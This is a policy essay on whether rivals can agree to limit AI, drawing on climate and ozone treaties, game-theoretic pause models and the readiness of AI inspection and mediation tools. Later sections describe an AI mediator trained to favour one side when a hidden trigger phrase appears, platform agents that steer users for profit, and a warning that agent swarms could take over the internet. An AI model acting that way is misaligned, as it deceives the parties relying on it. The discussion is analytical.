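Rivals could keep some of the benefits of both ignorance and knowledge by settling the terms in stages. They could agree on the form of a limit, and on compensation for whoever loses by it, before they know who is ahead. Later, they could use forecasts of the shared danger to decide how strict the limit should be. But they would need to choose the forecaster in advance, because once one side can see which forecast favours it, they will disagree about which to trust.

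## What does climate policy show about knowledge and agreement?

The players in the threshold games risked a few euros for an hour or so. Climate policy is a much longer test of whether shared knowledge helps rivals agree. Governments have had forecasts of global warming for almost fifty years and have negotiated over it for more than thirty. They face a social dilemma, because a country that burns coal gets all the electricity while the whole world shares the warming.

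### What governments knew and what they agreed

In 1979 a group convened by the US National Academy of Sciences, under the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that the Earth would eventually warm by 3°C, give or take 1.5°C, if the carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air doubled. From 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published a major report every five to eight years. The IPCC grew steadily more certain that people were causing the warming, but its estimate for a doubling of CO2 barely changed until 2021. That year it narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, the same as Charney's.

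Monitoring of CO2 emissions was good from early on. Governments and companies already count the coal, oil and gas they sell, so researchers can work out emissions from these records. The table's figures up to 2021 come from Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2024* (2025), which puts the uncertainty in the global total at about 5%. The 2026 figure is a projection from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

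| Year | Knowledge | Agreement | Fossil CO2 emissions, billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney's group expects 1.5–4.5°C from a doubling of CO2 | None | 19.6 |
| 1992 | First IPCC report (1990) gives the same range | UN climate convention | 22.5 |
| 1997 | Second report (1995) finds a "discernible human influence" | Kyoto Protocol | 24.4 |
| 2009 | Fourth report (2007) finds that people very likely caused most recent warming | Copenhagen Accord | 31.5 |
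| 2015 | Fifth report (2013) raises this to extremely likely | Paris Agreement | 35.4 |
| 2021 | Sixth report narrows the range to 2.5–4°C | Glasgow pact calls for less coal power | 37.0 |
| 2026 | UN finds that warming will exceed 1.5°C | No overall deal at the Antalya summit | 38.2 |

Emissions nearly doubled while the range of uncertainty halved.

The 1992 convention committed almost every government to keeping greenhouse gases below a dangerous level. Rich countries said they would aim to return to their 1990 emissions by 2000, but the target was not binding.

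The Kyoto Protocol was the most serious attempt at binding limits. Industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012, while developing countries had no targets. The United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the protocol. Canada, far above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for that period. The countries that stayed in met their targets as a group, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc. World fossil emissions still rose by 43% between 1997 and 2012.

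At Copenhagen in 2009, a few large emitters drafted an accord based on voluntary pledges. Several countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 made voluntary pledges the basis of a treaty. It aims to keep warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own pledge and faces no penalty for missing it.

### The position in late 2026

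The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares these pledges with the treaty's goals every year. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), the best path still available would require cutting emissions by 45% by 2035, and even then warming would peak at 1.7–1.8°C before falling. Current pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% if countries kept them all. Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 countries increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

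ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) reports that the world is heading for 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges, and 2.8°C on current policies. A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) had put the figure for kept pledges at 2.3–2.5°C. UNEP attributes the increase to revised records of past emissions and to the United States, which has left the Paris Agreement twice. It first left in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that it left again in January 2026 and is due to leave the 1992 climate convention in 2027.

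The latest summit, COP31 in Antalya, ended on 22 November without an overall agreement. Accounts differ on who was responsible. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the European Union, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed pact, which did not clearly refer to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union for threatening to walk out when many developing countries were ready to accept the text. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) puts more of the blame on a small group that blocked any mention of fossil fuels. None of these accounts describes a dispute about how the climate works.

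The summit did settle 36 narrower items, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. They included arrangements for a fund that helps poorer countries adapt.

### Why knowledge was not enough

Scott Barrett, the economist behind the threshold games, published a model in 1994 that helps explain this record. He asked which treaties can be self-enforcing when no court has authority over the countries that sign them.

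A simplified version with invented numbers has 100 identical countries. Cutting emissions costs a country 10 and benefits every country, itself included, by 4. No country cuts alone, because it would pay 10 to get 4. If all 100 cut, each gains 400 − 10 = 390.

Suppose some countries sign a treaty and cut emissions only if doing so benefits them as a group. Two signatories would each pay 10 and get 8, so they wouldn't cut. Three would each pay 10 and get 12. A treaty of three is stable because if one country left, the other two would stop cutting and it would lose its net gain of 2. A fourth country won't join because joining would cost it 10 and bring it only 4 more than it already gets for free. The treaty achieves 3% of what full cooperation would.

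In general, if a cut costs *c* and gives each country *b*, the treaty ends up with the smallest number of members *k* for which *kb* is at least *c*. If *b* is only 0.12, that number is 84. Most countries then join, but each would gain only 2 even if all of them cooperated. In this model, participation is broad mainly when cooperation adds little.

Better knowledge can therefore make broad agreement harder, which complicates forecasting. If countries in the model first believe that a cut is worth 0.12 to each of them, and research then shows that it is worth 4, they have far more to gain from cooperating. But the stable treaty shrinks from 84 members to 3, because a few countries now find it worthwhile to act without the rest. Better monitoring wouldn't help, since every country already knows who is cutting.

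The model leaves out differences in countries' size, their concern for their reputations and the other ways they can punish one another. Some models of repeated dealings support larger treaties. The Paris Agreement is weak evidence against Barrett, even though nearly every country joined it, because it lets each country choose its own pledge and so requires little that governments had not already decided to do.

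Countries also disagree about who should cut emissions. Rich countries caused most past emissions, while most of the growth now comes from poorer ones. A more accurate estimate of warming doesn't settle how much each should give up, or who should pay. At Antalya, developing countries wanted more money for adaptation and a decision on a proposed $120 billion target for it. They also objected to the European Union's carbon charge on imports.

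Opposition at home can defeat a deal that would benefit a country as a whole. Coal miners and oil companies know they would lose a lot from a limit on emissions, while the people it would protect are scattered and many are not yet born. Months before Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. US emissions rose in 2025, partly because of the rapid construction of data centres for AI (Harlan 2026, *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*).

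Knowledge still mattered in some ways. Fossil fuel companies spent years encouraging doubt about climate science, presumably because they thought public belief affected policy. Climate scientists have never located a single threshold for disaster, which is the kind of knowledge that helped players cooperate in Barrett and Dannenberg's games. Climate policy is therefore better evidence about how forecasts of damage affect agreement than about the effect of forecasting where a danger begins.

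### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded with less knowledge. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. When governments signed the protocol, researchers still disputed what had caused the hole, and computer models of ozone loss had not predicted it. The firmest evidence that CFCs were responsible came afterwards.

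The economics of limiting CFCs were much more favourable than those of limiting greenhouse gases. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont of the United States, made about a quarter. Giving up CFCs did not threaten any country's whole economy. An American government study found that a limit would be worth far more to the United States than it cost, even if no other country acted. In Barrett's terms, the benefit of acting (*b*) was larger than the cost (*c*) for the United States, the biggest producer, so it had no reason to free-ride.

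CFC substitutes were not ready in 1987, but companies had a good idea of how to make them. DuPont had indicated the year before that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market. The treaty's limit created that market, which helped bring about the technology that made the limit easier to keep. Replacing CFCs turned out cheaper than many in the industry had feared.

The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which changed the incentive to join. In the example with *c* = 10 and *b* = 4, a country outside a large treaty saves 10 and gives up 4, so it is 6 better off than if it joined. Suppose each member withholds trade worth 0.1 to every outsider. Once 60 countries have joined, an outsider loses trade worth 6, which cancels the advantage, and each further member adds to the loss. But a treaty with only ten members would put little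 pressure on the rest. The protocol therefore took effect only after at least 11 parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol at first required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. But the parties could tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote, which bound all of them without a new round of ratification. By 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would end nearly all CFC use by 1996. Developing countries had more time and, from 1990, a fund to help with the cost. Every UN member state eventually joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

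Climate talks have no comparable procedure because they generally proceed by consensus. European Parliament Research reports that the collapse at Antalya has strengthened calls to change this. But according to Chatterjee and Kung, the parties also failed to agree on how to make decisions and postponed that item to the next session.

Better measurement later helped enforce the ozone treaty. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government stepped up enforcement, and emissions soon fell sharply. The detection led to enforcement because China had already accepted a ban and had reasons to be seen keeping it.

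### Did knowledge achieve more than the emissions suggest?

Emissions might have risen much further without climate science and the agreements based on it. Scientists said in 2015 that the world could warm by as much as 5°C, according to e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The projection on current policies is now 2.8°C. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025) reports that UNEP credits the Paris Agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy. Greenhouse gas emissions have also grown more slowly, by 0.8% a year since 2016 compared with 1.7% a year in the previous 25 years.

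The treaty probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Subtracting 2.8°C from 5°C also exaggerates the change, because 5°C was the upper end of what scientists feared and 2.8°C is a central estimate. UNEP's projection for current policies fell by 0.3°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, but 0.1°C of that came from new methods.

Cheap solar power may have done more to limit emissions than any forecast of warming. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s. Since the Paris Agreement, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to UNEP's summary. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. Half of the emissions they avoid are in China, the largest emitter.

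In the treaty example, cheaper technology reduces *c*. If *c* falls from 10 to 3 while *b* stays at 4, every country gains by cutting emissions on its own, so none needs a treaty. Knowledge contributed indirectly. Concern about the climate led governments such as Germany's to subsidise solar power when it was expensive, and the larger market helped manufacturers cut costs. A few countries could start this process without waiting for others to agree.

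But cheap clean energy has not yet brought a lasting fall in emissions. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but attributes part of this to oil supply disruptions caused by the conflict with Iran. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%, so emissions may not fall at all.

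Methane offers a more direct test of monitoring. It is a powerful greenhouse gas that often escapes from oil and gas equipment. Satellites can now spot large leaks and trace many of them to a particular site, and UNEP runs a service that alerts governments and companies to these leaks. Stopping a leak is often cheap, partly because the operator can sell the gas it saves, so this should be one of the easiest cases for better information to lead to action.

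Yet UNEP reported in 2024 that only about 1% of its alerts had received a response. A year later the figure had risen to 12%, but a response doesn't always mean that anyone repaired the leak. Some operators may have lacked the staff or equipment to act. Most also faced no penalty for ignoring the alert, so the satellites meet only half of the deterrence condition.

### How AI differs from climate

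Barrett's model is more encouraging when only a few parties matter. If only three developers could build the most dangerous AI systems, the treaty of three in the example would include everyone, and each would know that leaving would end the deal. Few companies are at the frontier, and most of them are in two countries. Their chip supply chain also has very few manufacturers, so governments could restrict trade with outsiders much as the Montreal Protocol did. President Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call follows similar logic.

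These advantages may not last if, as Tyre expected, the number of capable developers keeps growing. The politics are also different from 1987, when the United States, home to the largest CFC producer, pushed for a strong treaty because it expected to benefit from one. Its current president sees little to gain from cooperating on AI, and a trade restriction is hard to organise when the country with the most leverage doesn't want the limit.

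Defecting from an AI agreement could also bring a much larger private gain than defecting from a climate treaty. A country that ignores a climate treaty saves money and may attract some factories, but burning more coal won't let it dominate the countries that cut back. An AI developer that breaks a limit may take its rivals' customers, or give its government a military advantage over theirs. Its gain may also grow as more rivals hold back, because it has less competition. In the climate example, a country that leaves a large treaty gains 6 however many others remain.

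Frontier AI has no obvious substitute either. CFC makers could sell other chemicals to the same customers, but AI companies would need a safer kind of system that kept most of the commercial and military value of the dangerous kind. Rivals would also have to believe it had that value.

Delay does harm in both climate policy and AI, but the harm could be harder to undo in AI. UNEP estimates that every five years of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming. A government that rejoins a climate agreement after four years has made the problem worse, but it can still help. If an advantage in AI became decisive within months, a rival that left an agreement and later changed its mind might find the earlier balance impossible to restore. AI's dangers are also harder to measure than emissions, which negotiators have measured for decades in an agreed unit, the tonne of CO2.

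### Which coordination tools the record counts against

Climate policy mainly suggests that forecasts of damage are not enough to make rivals agree. They had decades of increasingly confident warnings from a body that their governments had set up, and still could not agree who should bear the cost. An AI forecaster might be faster and more accurate, but that would not change who loses from a limit. The response to methane alerts similarly suggests that monitoring does little when it leads to no penalty, although the CFC-11 case shows that it can be very useful once a strong agreement exists.

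The evidence on negotiation tools is less clear. Professional diplomats have spent thirty years looking for wording that every country can accept, and at Antalya they failed because some countries refused to make concessions. An AI mediator that only improved the wording would probably have failed too. One that found a trade between climate finance and fossil fuels might have done better, but nobody has tested this.

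Climate policy has barely tested confidential inspection or strong commitment tools. Inspectors can estimate a country's fossil emissions from its fuel records without seeing military secrets, so fear of spying has not been a main obstacle to climate treaties. Climate policy therefore provides little evidence about whether confidential inspection could make an AI agreement possible. Climate treaties have also never included strong automatic penalties, so their failures don't show that better commitment tools would fail. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions are some evidence that such penalties can work if enough important countries choose to impose them.

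## Will the tools arrive before competition makes restraint too costly?

Mediators, inspectors and binding promises won't help if they start working only after restraint has become too damaging for rivals. The claim that agreement will be easier later therefore depends on these tools becoming good enough for rivals who distrust each other before restraint starts to hurt some necessary party more than an agreement would help it. Both changes will happen in stages, since the tools will mature at different speeds and some parties will find restraint too damaging before others do.

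### How ready are the tools?

The table is a rough judgement for late 2026, based on the experiments and designs already described. "Hostile states" means governments that expect each other to cheat.

| Tool | Usable today for low stakes? | Usable between hostile states? | Technical work remaining | Adoption, law and trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Yes | To prepare for talks, but not to set terms | Detecting lies and hidden steering | Participants with the power to act on what they agree |
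| Negotiation | Yes, for small trades | To search for packages that diplomats then check, but not to handle secrets | Resistance to planted instructions; sealed hardware | Ministries that agree on priorities; ratification |
| Arbitration | For small disputes with digital records | No | Weighing conflicting evidence; showing neutrality | A court or escrow holder that carries out rulings |
| Inspection | Probably, in a room that both sides guard | Chip counts and guarded entrances within a year or two of a decision; AI auditors not yet | Tamper-proof hardware; finding hidden chips and forged records | Legal access to sites; confidence that inspectors aren't spying |
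| Commitment | Yes, with code contracts and small deposits | No | Sealed processors that both sides can check | A deposit holder that a great power cannot overrule |

The step in the last column could take longer than the one before it. Suppose engineers need two years to develop an inspection device and one year to install it, and governments need two years to negotiate and ratify a treaty. If governments wait for a finished device before they start negotiating, the whole process takes five years. If they negotiate while the engineers develop the device, it takes three.

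Nuclear specialists Panda and McKeon (2026) conclude in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. They add that people who draw on nuclear history often confuse two kinds of checking. International inspectors use an established system to look inside a country for civilian material that could go into weapons. Arms control between states has no standard system, so each agreement needs its own protocol. With a working AI inspection device, governments would still have to define what counts as a breach.

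A recent audit shows that trust is hard to earn even in friendlier conditions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence behind them, to avoid helping other developers. A confidential auditor would similarly report an answer and withhold the data. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic had agreed to the audit, and a rival government would have more reason to dispute the result.

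### How fast is AI improving?

METR tracks AI progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For the November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The hypothetical engineers described earlier would need about two years to develop their inspection device. If the horizon kept doubling every four months for two years, it would grow 64-fold.

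METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they double every four months, that would shift the date of any milestone by only about five months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

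Progress is slower on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding success, which works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics.

This unevenness weakens the claim that agreement will be easier later. Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments, which can be checked automatically, so the skills that intensify competition are among the easiest to train. Some coordination tasks can also be checked this way, such as turning an agreement into code or finding gaps in a computing log. But no automatic check can show whether an arbitrator is neutral or whether a delegate has understood its country's interests.

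*Coordination explosion before intelligence explosion...?*, a speculative forum post, was more hopeful. It suggested that language models might transform coordination before they became very dangerous, because they were good at gathering and passing on information but seemed unlikely to become good at hacking or bioengineering. One reader replied that a model could learn to hack by practising against itself, because computers can simulate code. Another thought coordination would probably be the last problem anyone solved, since people had tried so hard for so long. The reply about hacking now looks more accurate than the post. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet within as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

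### What makes restraint more expensive?

Tyre expected the number of capable developers to grow, and an agreement becomes more fragile with every party whose compliance it needs. If each party complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all comply is 86% with three parties (0.95³) and 36% with twenty (0.95²⁰). Each of the twenty would have to comply with probability 0.992 to bring the chance back to 86%. In practice, compliance is likely to be correlated, because one breach may provoke others and good monitoring may keep all the parties compliant. The calculation also matters less if an agreement can survive a breach by a minor party.

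Cheaper computing and better training methods allow more developers to carry out dangerous training runs. Suppose such a run costs $1 billion today and the cost falls tenfold every two years. In four years it would cost $10 million, which many companies could afford. An agreement among today's leaders would then exclude most of the developers capable of such a run.

Dependence on AI agents makes restraint less valuable to the parties to an agreement. Suppose both sides in the two-rival example have handed work to agents that the agreement would restrict, and taking it back would lower each side's payoff by 1. Mutual restraint is then worth 2 instead of 3, while a race still gives 1, so each side can give up at most 1 for monitoring instead of 2. A cheater keeps its agents and still gets 5 if nobody catches it, so the detection rate needed for deterrence rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If taking the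 work back lowered payoffs by 2, neither side would gain anything from the agreement. This applies mainly to limits on how people use agents, because a limit on training more powerful models would let firms keep the agents they have.

The advantage gained by cheating may also be growing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that the capabilities of Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. At twice the earlier pace, a secret lead of three months brings as much progress as six months used to. Across METR's range, it brings as much as about four to nine months did. However, the finding compares Anthropic only with its own past, so it doesn't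 show how quickly a rival could catch up.

### A pause that gets harder to keep

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out the most detailed proposal for a long period of restraint, called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers train models only in audited ones. The AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. It wants something similar soon because it thinks companies will probably build AI that is smarter than people within one to ten years.

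Plan A deals with the conflict between transparency and secrecy by giving up most of the secrecy. Cotra (2026) explains in *Total research transparency would be nice* that, under the plan, everyone could see almost anything one AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs. Governments would then not need a machine that inspects secrets without revealing them, but they would have to accept far more exposure than they usually have in arms control.

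In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) asks how long two countries would keep to such a pause. Gan takes several numbers from the AI Futures Project and assumes that one country leads the other by six months. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's discoveries, which closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stops, the follower has less to absorb as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

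If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause begins with more computing power and catches up sooner. The response window shrinks from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years.

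Inspectors have to catch a cheater within that window. In the model, they discover cheating at random, an average of *m* times per month, so their chance of catching a cheater within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Each country gets 2.5 from cooperation, 3.2 from a successful breach and 1.0 from a race. A cheater who is caught ends up in a race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. *m* must therefore be at least 0.383/*w*, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

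Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The deterrence and participation conditions can both hold only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months. The window falls below that length 18.9 months into the pause. Until then, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because a race is also a stable outcome.

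| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Responding to a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race, not 50% | 2.9 |
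| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research | Never possible |

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, which reduces the temptation to cheat and increases what each side will pay for monitoring. If monitoring costs are halved, the planned 36-month pause sets the limit at 31.8 months. Beyond that limit, a secret project would not have time to catch up before both countries resumed work. If monitoring costs are doubled, the countries would need a window of 13.8 months, longer than the 12 they have at the start.

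The model also shows how quickly inspection tools would have to improve. The highest monitoring cost that both countries will accept is proportional to the response window. It starts at 47 in Gan's units and falls to about 22.5 after two years. If the actual cost starts at 27, better tools need to cut it by only 17% over those two years to keep cooperation possible. If it starts at 54, a 13% cut would be enough to make an agreement possible. Modest improvements could therefore allow an agreement to begin or extend one.

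These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, and no evidence supports those particular values. The example's pause also begins when AI can first automate machine-learning engineering, an earlier stage than in Plan A, and lasts three years instead of Plan A's five.

The most important assumption is that computing power keeps growing, because that growth shrinks the window. If the countries also agreed to stop adding chips, and kept to the agreement, the window in the model would stay the same length. They would have to give up the commercial use of the chips they would otherwise have added, and inspectors would have to look for hidden chips.

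Gan also assumes that a breach succeeds once the follower passes the paused leader. In the simulation, though, the leader resumes work on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. So the breach succeeds only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to attack. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

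A detection rate of 32% may also be too low for a government worried about its survival, since 68% of breaches would go undetected. To cut that share to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperation. The model leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspections reveal, both of which would make agreement harder. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier.

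### Could restraint get easier with time?

One of Gan's variations gives a reason to wait, because an agreement may not be possible at first. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. With that much risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather stay paused than resume racing, so its threat to resume is not believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. The threat becomes believable after about six months, which makes cooperation possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

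Public alarm could also make restraint easier. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers petitioned the US government, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Amodei then called for a slowdown. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Fear of catastrophe also put AI at the top of the agenda for the coming meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

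The written results were much weaker. Neither the White House accord nor the channel between the United States and China limits how fast anyone develops AI. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces were still pushing for faster development. Three months is a short time to judge by, but so far alarm has changed what leaders discuss more than what they will agree to.

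Alarm helps most when both sides conclude that racing is dangerous for everyone. An accident in one country could instead persuade its rival that the country is far ahead, or that it is careless enough to lose its lead. Alarm also doesn't settle what each side would get from a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to bring about a mutual one. Similarly, in Gan's model, when the leader expects 60% of control in a race, the follower gains less from cooperating and the agreement lasts less than three months.

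Plan A relies on alarm to get governments to start making a deal. Cotra describes how public pressure might grow after further shocks from powerful models and as people worry about their jobs. Governments would then quickly make a crude deal and improve it later. This could work only if crude tools already existed, since a panicking government can't wait two years for an inspection device.

Rivals could also prepare by agreeing in advance on warning signs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust between the two countries. If they had already agreed on the response, they wouldn't have to negotiate it during a crisis. They would still need warning signs that appear before the damage is irreversible and that neither side can hide.

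### Can people speed up the tools?

People can help the tools arrive sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write Plan A, urges hardware specialists to build verification devices and auditing tools that protect secrets. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, he also recommends kits that would let existing chips run models but not train them. He thinks companies should set up divisions for this work. Panda and McKeon likewise want technical preparation to begin even while a political opening seems unlikely.

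Money can shorten some of the delays. Several teams can develop competing devices at once, and paid attackers can look for flaws before a treaty depends on the devices. Money can't do as much to shorten the time it takes for users to gain confidence in an arbitrator, or for factories to make new chips and owners to install them.

AI could help build the tools, but it also speeds up the competition. Suppose a tool needs 24 months of work and competition will rule out an agreement after 18. If AI doubles the speed of both, the tool takes 12 months and the deadline arrives in nine, so the tool is still late. If extra staff and funding first reduce the work to 16 months, the same doubling delivers the tool in eight months, one month before the deadline. General progress in AI will therefore not get a late tool finished in time unless someone also directs a larger share of people, money and computing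 power towards it.

Even doubling the speed of the work AI can help with may not deliver hardware in time. If installation takes six of the tool's 16 months and AI cannot shorten it, doubling the speed of the other ten still leaves a total of 11 months, past the nine-month deadline. METR's staff also found that AI is not yet much help with designing tests that show whether a model is dangerous. Registering chips and guarding data centres require neither new hardware nor better AI judgement, so governments could start both as soon as they were willing.

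## Who would control the tools?

A confidential AI mediator learns what each side would settle for, and an AI auditor reads the files that a company most wants to hide. Whoever runs such a tool may be able to read those secrets, favour one side, refuse service, or change the model after people rely on it. Even a tool that is ready in time could therefore be useless to rivals who don't trust whoever runs it.

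### What each owner could do

An AI company that hosts a model can usually record what its users send, unless the model runs on hardware that the company's staff can't see into. It can train the model to favour the company's interests and replace it with a new version at any time. It can turn customers away, as Anthropic did in September 2025 when it barred majority Chinese-owned companies. Krier accepts that providers will set their own terms and may refuse subjects that could hurt their brand. He relies on competition to keep agents loyal, since users can leave a provider whose agent exploits them. But users have to notice the exploitation first, and those with the weaker agents in Project Deal barely did. Two governments would also struggle to switch mediators halfway through a negotiation, because both would have to accept the replacement.

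An online platform can provide its own AI agents to users, and it can slow down or block the agents that users bring. Shahidi and colleagues call the platform's own agents "bowling-shoe" agents, because the platform provides them to visitors much as a bowling alley provides shoes. These agents are easy to use and can draw on data that outsiders can't see. But they may steer users towards whatever earns the platform most, and users can't easily take them elsewhere. If a job site supplied agents to both applicants and employers, it could learn the lowest wage an applicant would take and the highest an employer would pay.

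A state can order companies on its territory to hand over records, alter a product or cut off a foreign customer. An international body would have no market share to protect, but it would have to rent computing power, and probably a model, from companies that are subject to some state's orders. It would also need experts from its member states, and a member can exploit that, as the United States reportedly did when the CIA used inspection visits in Iraq.

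Open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, avoid some of these problems. No provider can read the conversation, withdraw the service or change the model without notice. But B could alter its own copy of an auditor, so A would still need proof of which version B was running. Users can also remove safeguards against misuse.

### When a rival built the mediator

Governments have good reason to suspect a tool that looks neutral. During the Cold War, many bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged many of its machines so they could read the messages. When the United States mediated between Egypt and Israel at Camp David in 1978, American intelligence was secretly monitoring the Egyptian president's communications with Cairo.

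Bias in an AI mediator could be harder to find than a flaw in a cipher. People may trust a process in which an AI facilitator is steering them, as the experiment on charity donations showed. Testers can swap the names of two countries and see whether the mediator's proposals change. That would reveal a general preference for one country, but it would not detect training that favours a country only in rare circumstances, such as when a particular phrase appears.

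Rivals could build an AI mediator together. They would agree on the training data and the tests, and each would keep a copy of the finished model. But they would have to reveal methods to each other's engineers that they would rather keep secret, and agree on questions such as how the model should describe a disputed border. Starting from an open model would save most of the work, but they would inherit whatever its developer had put into it.

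They could instead duplicate the tool. To check B, each side would install its own auditor in the same sealed room to read the same files. A would trust a clean report from its own auditor. If A's auditor reported a breach and B's did not, B could cite its own auditor's report, but B would have had a strong incentive to build an auditor that would clear it. Duplication can narrow a dispute to particular files, but someone still has to settle the disagreement about them.

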